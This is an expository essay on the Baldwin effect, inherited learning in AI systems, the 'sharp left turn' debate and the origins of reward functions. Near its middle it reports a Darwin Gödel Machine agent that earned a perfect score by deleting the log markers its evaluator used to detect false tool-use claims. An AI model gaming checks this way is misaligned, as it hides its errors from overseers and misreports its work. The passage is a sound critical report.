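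### Why some switches stay open

Selection pressure to fix the last few switches genetically also becomes weak in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. Replacing an organism's only undecided gene with a correct one raises its fitness by just 0.2%, because learning sets a single switch in two trials on average. About 45% of all genes were still undecided at the end of their run.

Harvey could not reproduce a figure that high. In his runs the share usually levelled off between 5% and 20%, and he thought weak selection only partly explained why ? genes persisted. Within about ten generations of the first successful organism appearing, half or more of the population's genes typically came from it, including whichever ? genes it happened to have. Random drift then spread some of these ? genes to every organism. By generation 500, this had happened to at least one gene in 19 of his 20 runs, and without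 mutation a gene that is ? in every organism can never change.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, objected that the 1987 result showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. For a learned behaviour to become innate, the ? genes must also disappear. They ran the simulation many times, each time until all 1,000 organisms were genetically identical. The fully correct set of genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimated that without learning it would take over in about 9 runs in 100 million.

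They also found that learning can be too easy. An organism allowed 1,000 trials can set several switches with almost no loss of fitness, so it gains little from being born with them set. By their formula, around 250 trials would give the correct genes the best chance of taking over. An engineer who wants an outer search to build a skill into an agent therefore has to make learning the skill reduce the agent's fitness, or the search will leave the agent to learn it.

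The simulation proves that the Baldwin effect is possible and can be very large, but not that it is common. Fontanari and Santos doubt that nature contains many structures that are useless until complete. Hinton and Nowlan themselves wrote that the effect would be of little interest to biologists who believe that evolution can usually improve fitness in small steps even without learning.

### Inherited goals and learned actions

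Hinton and Nowlan's organisms stop changing their switches when they find the right combination, so they must be able to recognise success. This ability has to evolve before learning can help. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue more generally, in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, that learning improves an animal's fitness only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness, such as feeling pain when something damages its body. They also argue that this evaluation has to evolve along with the behaviour, and they simulated populations in which it did.

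*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes simulated creatures that each have two neural networks. One rates the creature's current situation, using weights that come from its genes and stay fixed for life. The other chooses actions, and RL adjusts it so that actions followed by a better rating become more likely. Evolution, rather than a programmer, therefore determines which situations are rewarding, and RL finds actions that lead to them. A creature whose genes give a high rating to being near predators will learn to approach them, and will probably die before it has many offspring.

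Evolution gets very little information from each life, essentially the number of offspring, whereas an animal's senses supply information all the time. *Learning and evolution* points out that this sensory information indicates only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. An inherited evaluation can turn it into a reward signal, which lets the animal correct its behaviour many times before selection acts once.

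### Inheriting a readiness to learn

Evolution can also make a behaviour easier to learn without making any of it innate. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, treated a neural network's starting weights as its genes. In each generation, they trained every network briefly by gradient descent, scored it, and made offspring from the best ones. Each offspring inherited its parent's weights from before training, with random noise added. Training could therefore affect which networks reproduced but not the weights they passed on.

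They first tried this on the task of balancing a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps without training, no better than random networks. Networks that evolved or trained in the ordinary way managed all 1,000. In the second task, networks learned the attributes of various plants and animals. The evolved networks were again no better than random ones before training, but they learned faster. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes through the data to master the task, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved.

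No instinct appeared because Midler and Pan Vazquez scored their networks only after training, so a network gained nothing from being competent beforehand. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, by contrast, lose fitness with every trial they need, so being born with the answer is an advantage. An outer loop can therefore produce either an instinct or an aptitude, depending on when fitness is measured.

Evolving this aptitude must have taken far more than the 1,449 passes it saved, because each of the 4,000 generations included some training. The search would be worthwhile only if many later networks started from the same weights. The researchers measured the gain on the task for which the networks had evolved, so it isn't clear how far it would carry over to other tasks.

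### Copying what was learned

Inheritance is Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, when parents pass on improvements they acquired during their lives. Hinton and Nowlan explained why this would be hard for an animal even if its cells could rewrite its genes. Genes affect behaviour through development and learning, which are long and partly random processes. Storing a new skill in the genes would require working backwards through those processes to calculate which genetic changes would produce it. When a machine's "genes" are the same weights that it adjusts as it learns, an engineer can pass on its improvements without this calculation by copying the file of weights.

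Many experiments that simulate evolution use this shortcut. In the genomic bottleneck experiments described earlier, the small network copied weights that the large one had learned, so the inheritance was Lamarckian. But the shortcut can reduce variety. VentureBeat's *New deep reinforcement learning technique helps AI to evolve* describes a system in which simulated creatures pass on their body plans but not what they have learned. The system produced creatures with two, three and four legs, some with arms, whereas systems in which offspring inherit both their parents' bodies and their learning tend to converge on a single design.

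Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much faster inherited learning can be. In their model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, and only individuals whose action suits that state reproduce. A lineage that always takes the same action eventually dies out, much as the annual plants did when all their seeds sprouted at once. In the lineage that grows fastest over time, the share of members taking each action equals the probability of the state that action suits. For example, if the first state occurs in 60% of generations, 60% of members take the action suited to the first state.

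Suppose the first state used to occur in 40% of generations and now occurs in 60%, and one individual in 10,000 happens to belong to a lineage that already behaves in the new way. Lo and Zhao counted the generations the population needs to recover 99% of the growth it loses by behaving in the old way.

| Type of evolution | What happens to the badly adapted lineage | Generations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
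| Darwinian | Its behaviour stays fixed until the other lineage replaces it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation learns a tenth of the remaining difference and passes it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Each generation tries a variant that removes up to half of the difference, then learns as above | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | Each generation tries ten such variants, keeps the best, then learns as above | 3.9 |

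Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behaviour is rare. The well-adapted lineage takes about 114 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to half of the population. Lamarckian evolution doesn't depend on a rare lineage spreading. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in behaviour, so reducing it to about a hundredth requires shrinking the difference to a tenth, which takes 22 generations at 10% per generation.

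Inherited learning isn't always faster than selection alone in the long run. In this example, if each generation learned less than 7.8% of the remaining difference, the loss would eventually shrink faster without learning. Learning makes the badly adapted lineage nearly as fit as the other one, which weakens selection between them, just as easy learning protects the ? genes from selection in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. If a variant can remove at most half of the difference, even searching an unlimited number of variants wouldn't quite double the long-run rate that one variant gives.

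The large gains in the table also depend on the assumption that learning and search always move towards the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao dropped this assumption by giving the evaluator, which picks the best variant, a mistaken target. The lineage approached the mistaken target just as quickly, its measured performance kept improving, and adding variants only made it arrive sooner. Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because it depends on actual reproduction rather than on the evaluator, but it is slow when the mistake is small. If the target were 55% instead of 60%, the correct lineage would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

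### Pope's argument about culture

People pass on what they learn without changing their genes. The human brain has changed little over the past 100,000 years, while human abilities have grown from making stone tools to landing on the Moon. Some AI safety researchers expect AI to make a similar leap. In 2022 Nate Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. He used human evolution as his main analogy.

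Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the surge in human capabilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only genetic changes survive, and those accumulate slowly. Culture let each human generation build on some of what the previous one had learned.

Pope estimated that a brain, at two updates a second for 20 years, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

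This calculation treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative, which makes the result very uncertain. MacKay estimates that selection in a sexual species can add as much as about 10,000 bits to the genome per generation. If a brain update provides one bit, one ten-thousandth of a lifetime's learning is 120,000 bits, only 12 times as much. The ratio could also be higher, because a population contains many learners and Pope thought that a brain update was probably more informative than an evolutionary one. Learning would still contribute more than selection, but the figure of 100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

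He then argued that AI training has no comparable waste to remove. Billions of steps of learning take place within each life, but the results are lost and evolution itself advances only one step. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the weights. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering that computation would make little difference.

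Pope did not rule out rapid progress. He named two ways in which it might happen: AIs could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance. (He also argued that humans' departure from genetic fitness is no evidence that trained AIs will depart from human values, which is a separate question.)

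### Did death really erase everything?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputed the biology. Animals pass information to their young in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation, hormones in the womb and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. The rhesus monkeys that learned to fear snakes by watching a video, for example, acquired another monkey's knowledge without being bitten. Kulveit asked why, if such channels were so useful and existed long before humans, evolution had not already used them to produce a 100,000-fold gain.

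Kulveit suggested another explanation, that culture became a second evolutionary search once the average idea spread to more than one new person. This search ran on brains instead of genes, and it soon found fire, language and trade. On this account, humans crossed that threshold, and the amount of information parents could pass to their children may not have been what held their ancestors back. Kulveit didn't claim to know this was right, but he argued that nobody understands the human surge well enough to conclude that its cause is absent from AI.

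Many of the channels he listed carry little information. A dam shelters young beavers but doesn't teach them to build one, and a hormone can adjust development without conveying a technique. Imitation is the main exception, but copying an action conveys much less than explaining why it works. Pope can therefore accept that death never erased everything animals learned and still maintain that humans preserved far more than other animals. But he can't be confident that this alone produced the surge.

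### How much evidence is one surge?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objected to discarding the human case as evidence just because someone has explained it. He argued that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would have taken that as a reason to expect steady progress in AI, so the opposite observation should count for something. He also thought Pope's two routes to rapid progress looked very much like culture. AIs that do AI research resemble people working out how to train other people, and AIs that look for training data resemble parents preparing lessons.

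Pope answered that an observation supports a theory only when it would be less likely if the theory were false. He thought evolution was so wasteful that the human surge would have happened whether or not learning systems in general are prone to surges.

Pope and Kulveit are applying the same rule with different numbers. Suppose the human surge was certain if there is a general tendency towards surges, and had probability x if there isn't. Observing the surge then multiplies the odds of a general tendency by 1/x. If x is 0.95, the odds hardly change, and if x is 0.5, they double. Kulveit's doubts about the cause are reasons to choose a lower x. But a single case can't settle the matter unless x is very small, and Pope's explanation is good enough to make such a small x unlikely.

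### Generating, selecting and accumulating

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but argues that Pope left out most of what makes culture powerful. Progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's argument is about how much information passes between generations, which is part of generating and sharing ideas. Language models already absorb huge amounts of human knowledge, so they have no leap left to make on that measure. They could still make one by getting better at selecting ideas and building on them.

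Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice. An AI can use a chess program or a proof checker to find out whether it is right, but no such tool exists for philosophy, military strategy or running a business. Byrnes therefore rejects the idea that gathering new data is the main limit on how far an AI could go. Good judgement determines which data are worth gathering and what to make of them.

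In January 2025 he thought that publicly available models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. A person who discovers a mistake can permanently stop believing it, but a model could correct itself only within a conversation. Its weights stayed the same, so the correction was lost when the conversation ended. Kulveit had similarly observed that if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new chat, the explanation is lost. This looks a lot like the waste that Pope attributed to evolution, except that the loss comes at the end of a conversation instead of at death.

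### AI that builds on its own results

By 2026, AI systems were keeping some of the learning they used to lose. Lo and Zhao describe how about 10,000 AI agents, working in parallel, produced a result that OpenAI announced in September. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. They tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. They found the proof in about 88 hours and spent another 17 translating it into the proof-checking language Lean and verifying it.

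The agents generated ideas, selected among them and accumulated the results, so Byrnes's description of public models in early 2025 no longer fits the most capable systems, at least in mathematics. The agents also don't seem to have depended entirely on an external judge. Formal checking came after the 88 hours of search, so they must have had some way to recognise a promising idea before they had a complete proof.

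Other systems pass on improvements they make to themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code, test the new versions and keep the successful changes for later generations. AIDE², an AI research agent, also rewrites its own code and evaluates the results. This is Lamarckian inheritance, although the agents pass on changes to their programs, not to the weights of the underlying language model.

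These systems are evidence against Pope's claim that AI has no such waste to remove, since saving what agents work out has proved valuable. They fit his forecast better, because AI contributing to AI research was one of his two routes to rapid progress, and nothing Lo and Zhao report resembles a 100,000-fold jump. Byrnes also expected the missing abilities to arrive more gradually than in a single training run. Neither forecast has been properly tested in subjects where a computer can't check the answer.

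When checking is unreliable, a system that accumulates changes preserves mistakes as well as discoveries. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools. It earned a perfect score by removing the markers in its logs that the evaluator used to detect such claims. A system that keeps its highest-scoring agents would pass that trick on to their descendants.

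## Where should an agent's reward function come from?

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but no animal's brain contains a signal for descendants, only signals for things like pain, sweetness and warmth. In simulations, indirect rewards like these often work better than the obvious approach of rewarding an agent for reaching its goal, because the agents have short lives, little foresight or a poor view of their surroundings. Researchers disagree about the extent to which more capable agents would need indirect rewards, and about how evolution came to reward people for things as abstract as social standing.

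### Why fitness makes a poor reward

Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, gives the main reason in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. A reward for surviving or reproducing would arrive too late for an animal to learn from, because the animal would already be dead or have failed to find a mate. A value function can pass credit back from a late reward to earlier actions, but only once the reward has arrived. Rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration come early and often enough to learn from.

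An animal also has no way to measure its inclusive fitness, which depends partly on relatives it may never meet. For agents in a simulation, *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes an extra reward for each living relative, equal to the share of the genotype they have in common. An agent with two living relatives, one sharing three quarters of its genotype and the other half, would get an extra 1.25. This reward can be calculated only because the computer keeps every genotype in memory.

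Even the reward for food comes from inside the animal. The brain produces it in response to sugar, for example, and responds less when the animal is full. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore treat the reward function as part of the animal's design, which evolution can alter like any other part. This lets them define what makes one reward function better than another.

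### Choosing a reward by its results

Their definition starts with a learning agent A, a set R of possible reward functions, a collection of environments and a fitness measure F. To test a reward function r, put the agent in an environment E picked at random, let it learn from r for a lifetime, and record everything that happens as a history h. The fitness measure turns the history into a score, F(h). The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score:

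r* = argmax E[F(h)], where r ranges over R and h is a history of A learning from r in E

The agent learns only from its reward, r. The outer loop uses the fitness measure, F, to compare whole lifetimes. The definition doesn't require r to resemble F, and Singh and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether it would.

In the first, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners vary from life to life. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Neighbouring corners are five moves apart, so even with a clear path and no failed moves, an agent that has just drunk would have only a 59% chance of reaching the food without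 becoming thirsty.

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard RL method. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions b available there, and α is the learning rate. The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Each estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for what comes next.

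Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a different set of values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Lives lasted 75,000 steps. These were the values in the best one:

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

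The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most. They differ by 0.04, which penalizes thirst even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included such a penalty. When the penalty was much larger than 0.04, the agents avoided thirst but ate too seldom.

The penalty for thirst probably helps because the agent learns the value of drinking sooner. If only eating brings a reward, the update rule raises the estimate for eating at the food first, then on a later visit the estimate for the square next to it, and so on back to the water. With the penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward on the next step. The small penalty for hunger probably helps too, because it pushes the agent to try every action. The estimates start near zero, so an action that has been penalized looks worse than one the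 agent hasn't tried. Reward functions that gave a positive value for eating and zero otherwise lacked this push and did very badly.

Every agent needs water, so that need ended up in the reward function. The location of the water differed between agents, so each agent had to learn it. Instinct and learning are divided in the same way, with instinct covering what stays constant and learning covering what varies.

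The second experiment produced something like curiosity. The grid held two boxes, and food escaped from a box unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the lid. In one version, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so the agent could gain no fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for most other situations (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which a psychologist would probably have called play, and they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with a reward based only on food only began learning how to get it at that point.

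Both results come from tiny worlds, and the researchers had already decided that the reward could depend on thirst or on the state of the boxes. The search only had to find the right numbers, whereas evolution started without a list of relevant variables.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Given unlimited time, Q-learning would have found the best behaviour without a penalty for thirst, so the extra reward must have been compensating for the agent's finite life. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that such rewards generally compensate for an agent's limitations. They simulated a bird that hunted for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors and planned a fixed number of moves ahead. If the worm was further away than that, a bird rewarded only for eating had no basis for choosing a direction and wandered at random.

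The researchers added a second reward, for actions that the bird had not taken recently from the same square, and searched for the best balance between the two. The second reward made no difference to a bird that couldn't look ahead, since it moved at random whatever its reward. It also didn't help a bird that could look eight moves ahead, because that was far enough to plan a route to any worm. It helped birds between these extremes a great deal, in some cases at least as much as looking two moves further ahead.

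In other experiments, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but misunderstood its world in some way. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| The bird's limitation | Random moves | Reward for worms only | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can't see a worm until it reaches it | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Can't tell two squares in a dark room apart | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
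| Doesn't learn that a fan always blows it away from the worm | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The comparison agent in the first row keeps track of where it has already looked. In the other two rows, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the trouble spot.

A simulated bird that couldn't see distant worms and was rewarded only for eating them found about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than it would have found by moving at random. When it was also rewarded for doing something different, it found nearly two thirds as many worms as the comparison agent, although its representation of the world was no better than before.

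In the dark room, the bird with the simple reward kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised places where the bird's predictions kept failing, so the bird with that reward took the long way round. The same reward also worked near the fan. A version with its coefficients rounded to simple numbers still came within about 3% of the comparison agent in both worlds, which suggests that some of these rewards are useful well beyond the world where a search found them.

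Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would gain nothing from extra rewards. If so, the right reward function depends on the agent as well as the goal, and a designer who improves the agent should search for a new reward function. A novelty bonus that helps a bird that plans only a few steps ahead could distract one that can plan its whole route.

### Sutskever's puzzle

Evolution could build in hunger and thirst fairly easily, because the body has sensors for them. People also care about what others think of them, and no sense organ detects that. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that it was "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". He could imagine the genome connecting reward neurons to a detector for a pleasant smell. But working out one's standing in a group takes a large part of the brain, and he couldn't see how the genome would attach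 a reward to the result. He also thought that social desires had evolved quickly and that nearly everyone has them, including people with serious mental and emotional problems.

He had considered the explanation that the genome might simply reward activity at a particular location in the cortex, since each region is usually in about the same place from one person to the next. He gave it up because some children lose half of their brain to surgery, and all the usual regions then develop in the half that remains. Patel added that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas, and he doubted that this stops them from wanting to be liked.

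### A part that learns and a part that steers

Marblestone thinks Byrnes has an answer. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes uses "learning subsystem" for the parts of the brain that he thinks start without useful content, including the cortex and amygdala. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends it rewards and other training signals. A squirrel and a person have broadly similar learning machinery, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while the person's rewards high status. Similarly, one learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on its reward.

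Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to tax software, which consists largely of specific rules about which form to use in which circumstances. A rule in the steering subsystem might be that an undernourished animal should feel hungry, find food more rewarding, grow more slowly and feel less pain.

In his account, each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse's escape from a looming shape can't rely on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories from experience. It may never develop neurons that respond to expanding dark blobs, and if it does, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons those will be. The steering subsystem therefore has a separate visual area, the superior colliculus, with detectors that work without learning. Sutskever's puzzle involves the same limit, since a person's idea of social standing is in the cortex, where the genome can't locate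 it.

### How a reflex gets attached to a word

Byrnes's solution is that parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone explained it to Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, using a spider as his example:

1. The superior colliculus detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. The steering subsystem triggers a flinch, which also counts as a negative reward.
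2. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, tries to predict the flinch up to a few seconds before it happens. Its inputs include concepts that the person has learned.
3. Connections from concepts that help to predict flinches grow stronger, and the others weaken.
4. The concept of a spider becomes active when the person sees a spider, but also when someone mentions one. The words "there's a spider on your back" can then set off the predictor, and with it the fear, with no spider in view.

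Suppose the prediction moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards certainty each time a flinch follows the concept. After five spiders, it reaches 67%. The genome doesn't need to specify which neurons represent spiders, because learning selects whichever neurons predict the flinch. This would work just as well if those neurons had developed in the other half of the brain, so it avoids the objection that defeated Sutskever's own explanation.

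Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks a brain may have hundreds or thousands of them. They would also let the genome encode a complex reward function in little DNA. Patel said that a reward function can be a single line of code and that a thousand such lines take up very little space. At 60 characters each, they would fill 60 kilobytes, a thousandth of the 60 megabytes of the human genome that selection preserves. Growing the equivalent circuits probably takes more information than writing the code.

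An experiment on rats by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge fits this account well. The rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of extremely salty water, which they found repulsive. The researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever appeared again, the rats went over and nibbled it, although it had never brought them anything pleasant. If their brains had stored only a value for the lever, that value would have been negative. The rats must have stored something closer to "salt is coming", which an innate rule could treat as good or bad depending on what the body needed. The experiment doesn't establish that the predictor and the rule are in the parts of the brain where Byrnes places them.

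Songbirds provide evidence that a reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, the young bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. The genome can't contain the older bird's song, so the brain must calculate the reward from a memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song stops changing.

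The theory explains social desires, which puzzled Sutskever, less convincingly. Marblestone imagined being embarrassed if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him explain LeCun's ideas badly. No one could have evolved a response to LeCun specifically, so a cruder cue would have to train the predictor, as the small dark shape does for spiders. Marblestone supposes that people have innate cues for status and friendliness, but he doesn't specify them.

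A model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012 shows how such a chain might start. It has an innate detector for one object causing another to move, and uses this to learn what hands look like. It then learns to tell where a person is looking, using the built-in assumption that people tend to look towards hands. This is a useful social skill built from simple cues, but it is a long way from wanting a colleague's respect. Marblestone himself describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

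### What a count of cell types can show

Marblestone's main evidence from anatomy is the variety of cell types in the steering subsystem. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues counted cell types in 12 major regions of the mouse brain and found the most in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla (*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, 2023). The midbrain, pons and medulla together form the brainstem. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues sorted the mouse's neurons into 5,205 groups by which genes were active in them (*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, 2023).

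Patel asked why each reward should need its own type of cell. Marblestone answered that two neurons need some way to recognise each other to connect without learning, most likely through proteins that only those cell types carry. So the variety of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem is roughly what one would expect if evolution had encoded many separate rules there.

But many of those rules may have nothing to do with reward. Chen and Macosko, for instance, illustrate the brainstem's need for specialised cells with swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence without letting food into the airway. A high count therefore suggests a lot of inherited machinery but doesn't show how much of it computes rewards. Their support for Byrnes is also not an independent test of his theory, since they credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems.

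Brain stimulation experiments provide good evidence that some innate circuits carry specific drives, including social ones. Activating specific groups of neurons in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or a state resembling loneliness, and stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has made human patients feel despair or shame. To find out how learned ideas reach those circuits, researchers would need to know how they are connected, but Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that nobody has a wiring diagram of any mammal's reward circuits.

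### Is one simple reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the abilities people associate with intelligence can all arise from maximising a single reward, provided that the environment is rich enough to require them. AGI might then need only one reward, even if evolution wrote hundreds. For example, a squirrel that is good at avoiding hunger has to recognise nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the hiding places. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where its nuts are. On this view, a designer would not have to reward these abilities separately, because each of them helps the squirrel to eat.

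Board games are the best evidence for this view. The chess program AlphaZero receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all its strategy by playing. Rewards for capturing pieces or controlling the centre would have built in human opinions about chess, some of them wrong.

However, AlphaZero could lose a huge number of games and keep learning, while a squirrel that fails to store enough food may die in its first winter. The bird that couldn't see its worms had a single simple reward and did worse than chance. Its world was far from rich, but a richer one would have made worms even harder to find by accident. Defenders of the simple reward can answer that the bird was a poor learner and that, if Sorg and colleagues are right, better learners need less help. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how much experience an agent can get. An engineer with a fast and accurate simulator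 can try the simple reward first, but one whose robot breaks when it falls probably needs more than that.

*Reward is enough* and the hungry-thirsty experiment are compatible, and they share an author, Satinder Singh. Satiation is a simple reward for a squirrel, but it is a substitute for fitness, and something had to select it. Theories that derive rewards from keeping the body near fixed set points, such as a normal temperature, have the same gap. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* observes that these theories rely on evolution to explain the set points.

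Byrnes raises the separate problem of how a learner gets started. He expects an AGI to need a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing. The drive could probably be switched off later, because by then an agent trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned that investigating surprises is useful. But an agent driven by curiosity alone could spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborn babies seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces, and Byrnes thinks an AGI might need a similar mechanism to guide its curiosity.

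RL researchers have run into a version of this problem. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which a curious agent could change the channel on a television. Each change showed it something new, and the agent learned its task much more slowly, though it sometimes succeeded eventually. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each general-purpose reward of this type fails in characteristic ways, and that combining some of them might cancel out their weaknesses.

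Even if one reward is enough to produce intelligence, the choice of reward affects what the agent will try to do. Byrnes points to people who understand the world well but seem to lack the usual social instincts. He infers that general intelligence doesn't require drives for sympathy or fairness, and that an AGI won't have them unless someone finds out how they work and puts them in.

### Searching for rewards with machines

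Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every combination on a list, which quickly becomes impractical. Running each of the 3,240 reward functions for one life of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps, and they had to average over many lives and several settings of the learning algorithm. In the 20,000-step version of the experiment with the boxes, running each of the 54,000 rewards for one life took over a billion steps. A more complicated world would need many more candidates and longer lives.

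Scott Niekum and colleagues later looked for a shortcut by evolving reward functions through genetic programming, in which small programs mutate and exchange parts. According to *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, they expected such searches to help most when environments vary, when conditions change during an agent's life and when lives are short. The hungry-thirsty experiment had both varying environments and short lives.

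Other methods use gradients to improve the reward. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward during the agent's life instead of waiting until the end to score it. Barto (2010) also worked on a method that started from a random reward function, followed the gradient of fitness, and found high-performing rewards in both the hungry-thirsty world and the world with boxes. Zeyu Zheng and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks in 2018, and in 2020 they trained a reward over many lifetimes. That reward still worked for other kinds of learning agents and after changes to how the environment responded to actions. When the environment changes, a learned policy usually has to change too, but a reward for the right things can still help the agent learn which new actions to take.

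More recently, researchers have had language models write reward functions as computer code. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) states the problem in almost the same form as Singh and colleagues did:

r* = argmax F(L(·; r))

Here L is the RL algorithm that trains an agent on the reward r, and F scores the trained agent. Singh's search could only vary the numbers attached to hunger and thirst. Candidate rewards now come from a language model, which can use what people have written about driving or walking to generate terms that nobody listed in advance.

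Many of these systems borrow the vocabulary of evolution:

| System | Where new rewards come from | What a reward must do to survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *REvolve* (2024) | A language model refines and recombines the best rewards | Produce driving that human judges rate highly |
| *R²E* (2026) | A language model crosses the two best rewards and mutates the result | Score well on measurements of the trained agent |
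| *Habitats* (2026) | One model suggests a change in behaviour and another writes the code | Train a policy that nothing else in the population beats on that reward |

*REvolve* shows the advantage of keeping fitness separate from reward. People find it hard to write a formula for good driving, but they can watch a trained driver and judge whether it drives well. A search through reward functions needs only these judgments as its measure of fitness, so it doesn't matter that an algorithm can't calculate a gradient from them. People couldn't score every turn of the wheel during training, so the reward function provides the step-by-step guidance, much as hunger does for an animal.

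*R²E* instructs its language model to make every component of a reward correspond to a clear behaviour, such as approaching the goal or avoiding collisions. This should make it easier to exchange components between rewards. It also makes the reward easier for a person to inspect than a neural network that outputs a number.

*Habitats* has no fixed task. It trains one policy on each reward and then tests every policy on every reward, so a population of 20 requires 400 tests. A reward survives only if the policy trained on it scores highest on it and beats random actions. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, agents with a penalty for thirst ate more than agents whose reward was based only on eating, so the food reward would have failed this test. The test therefore eliminates rewards that don't train agents well at what they measure, but it doesn't determine whether what they measure is worth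 having.

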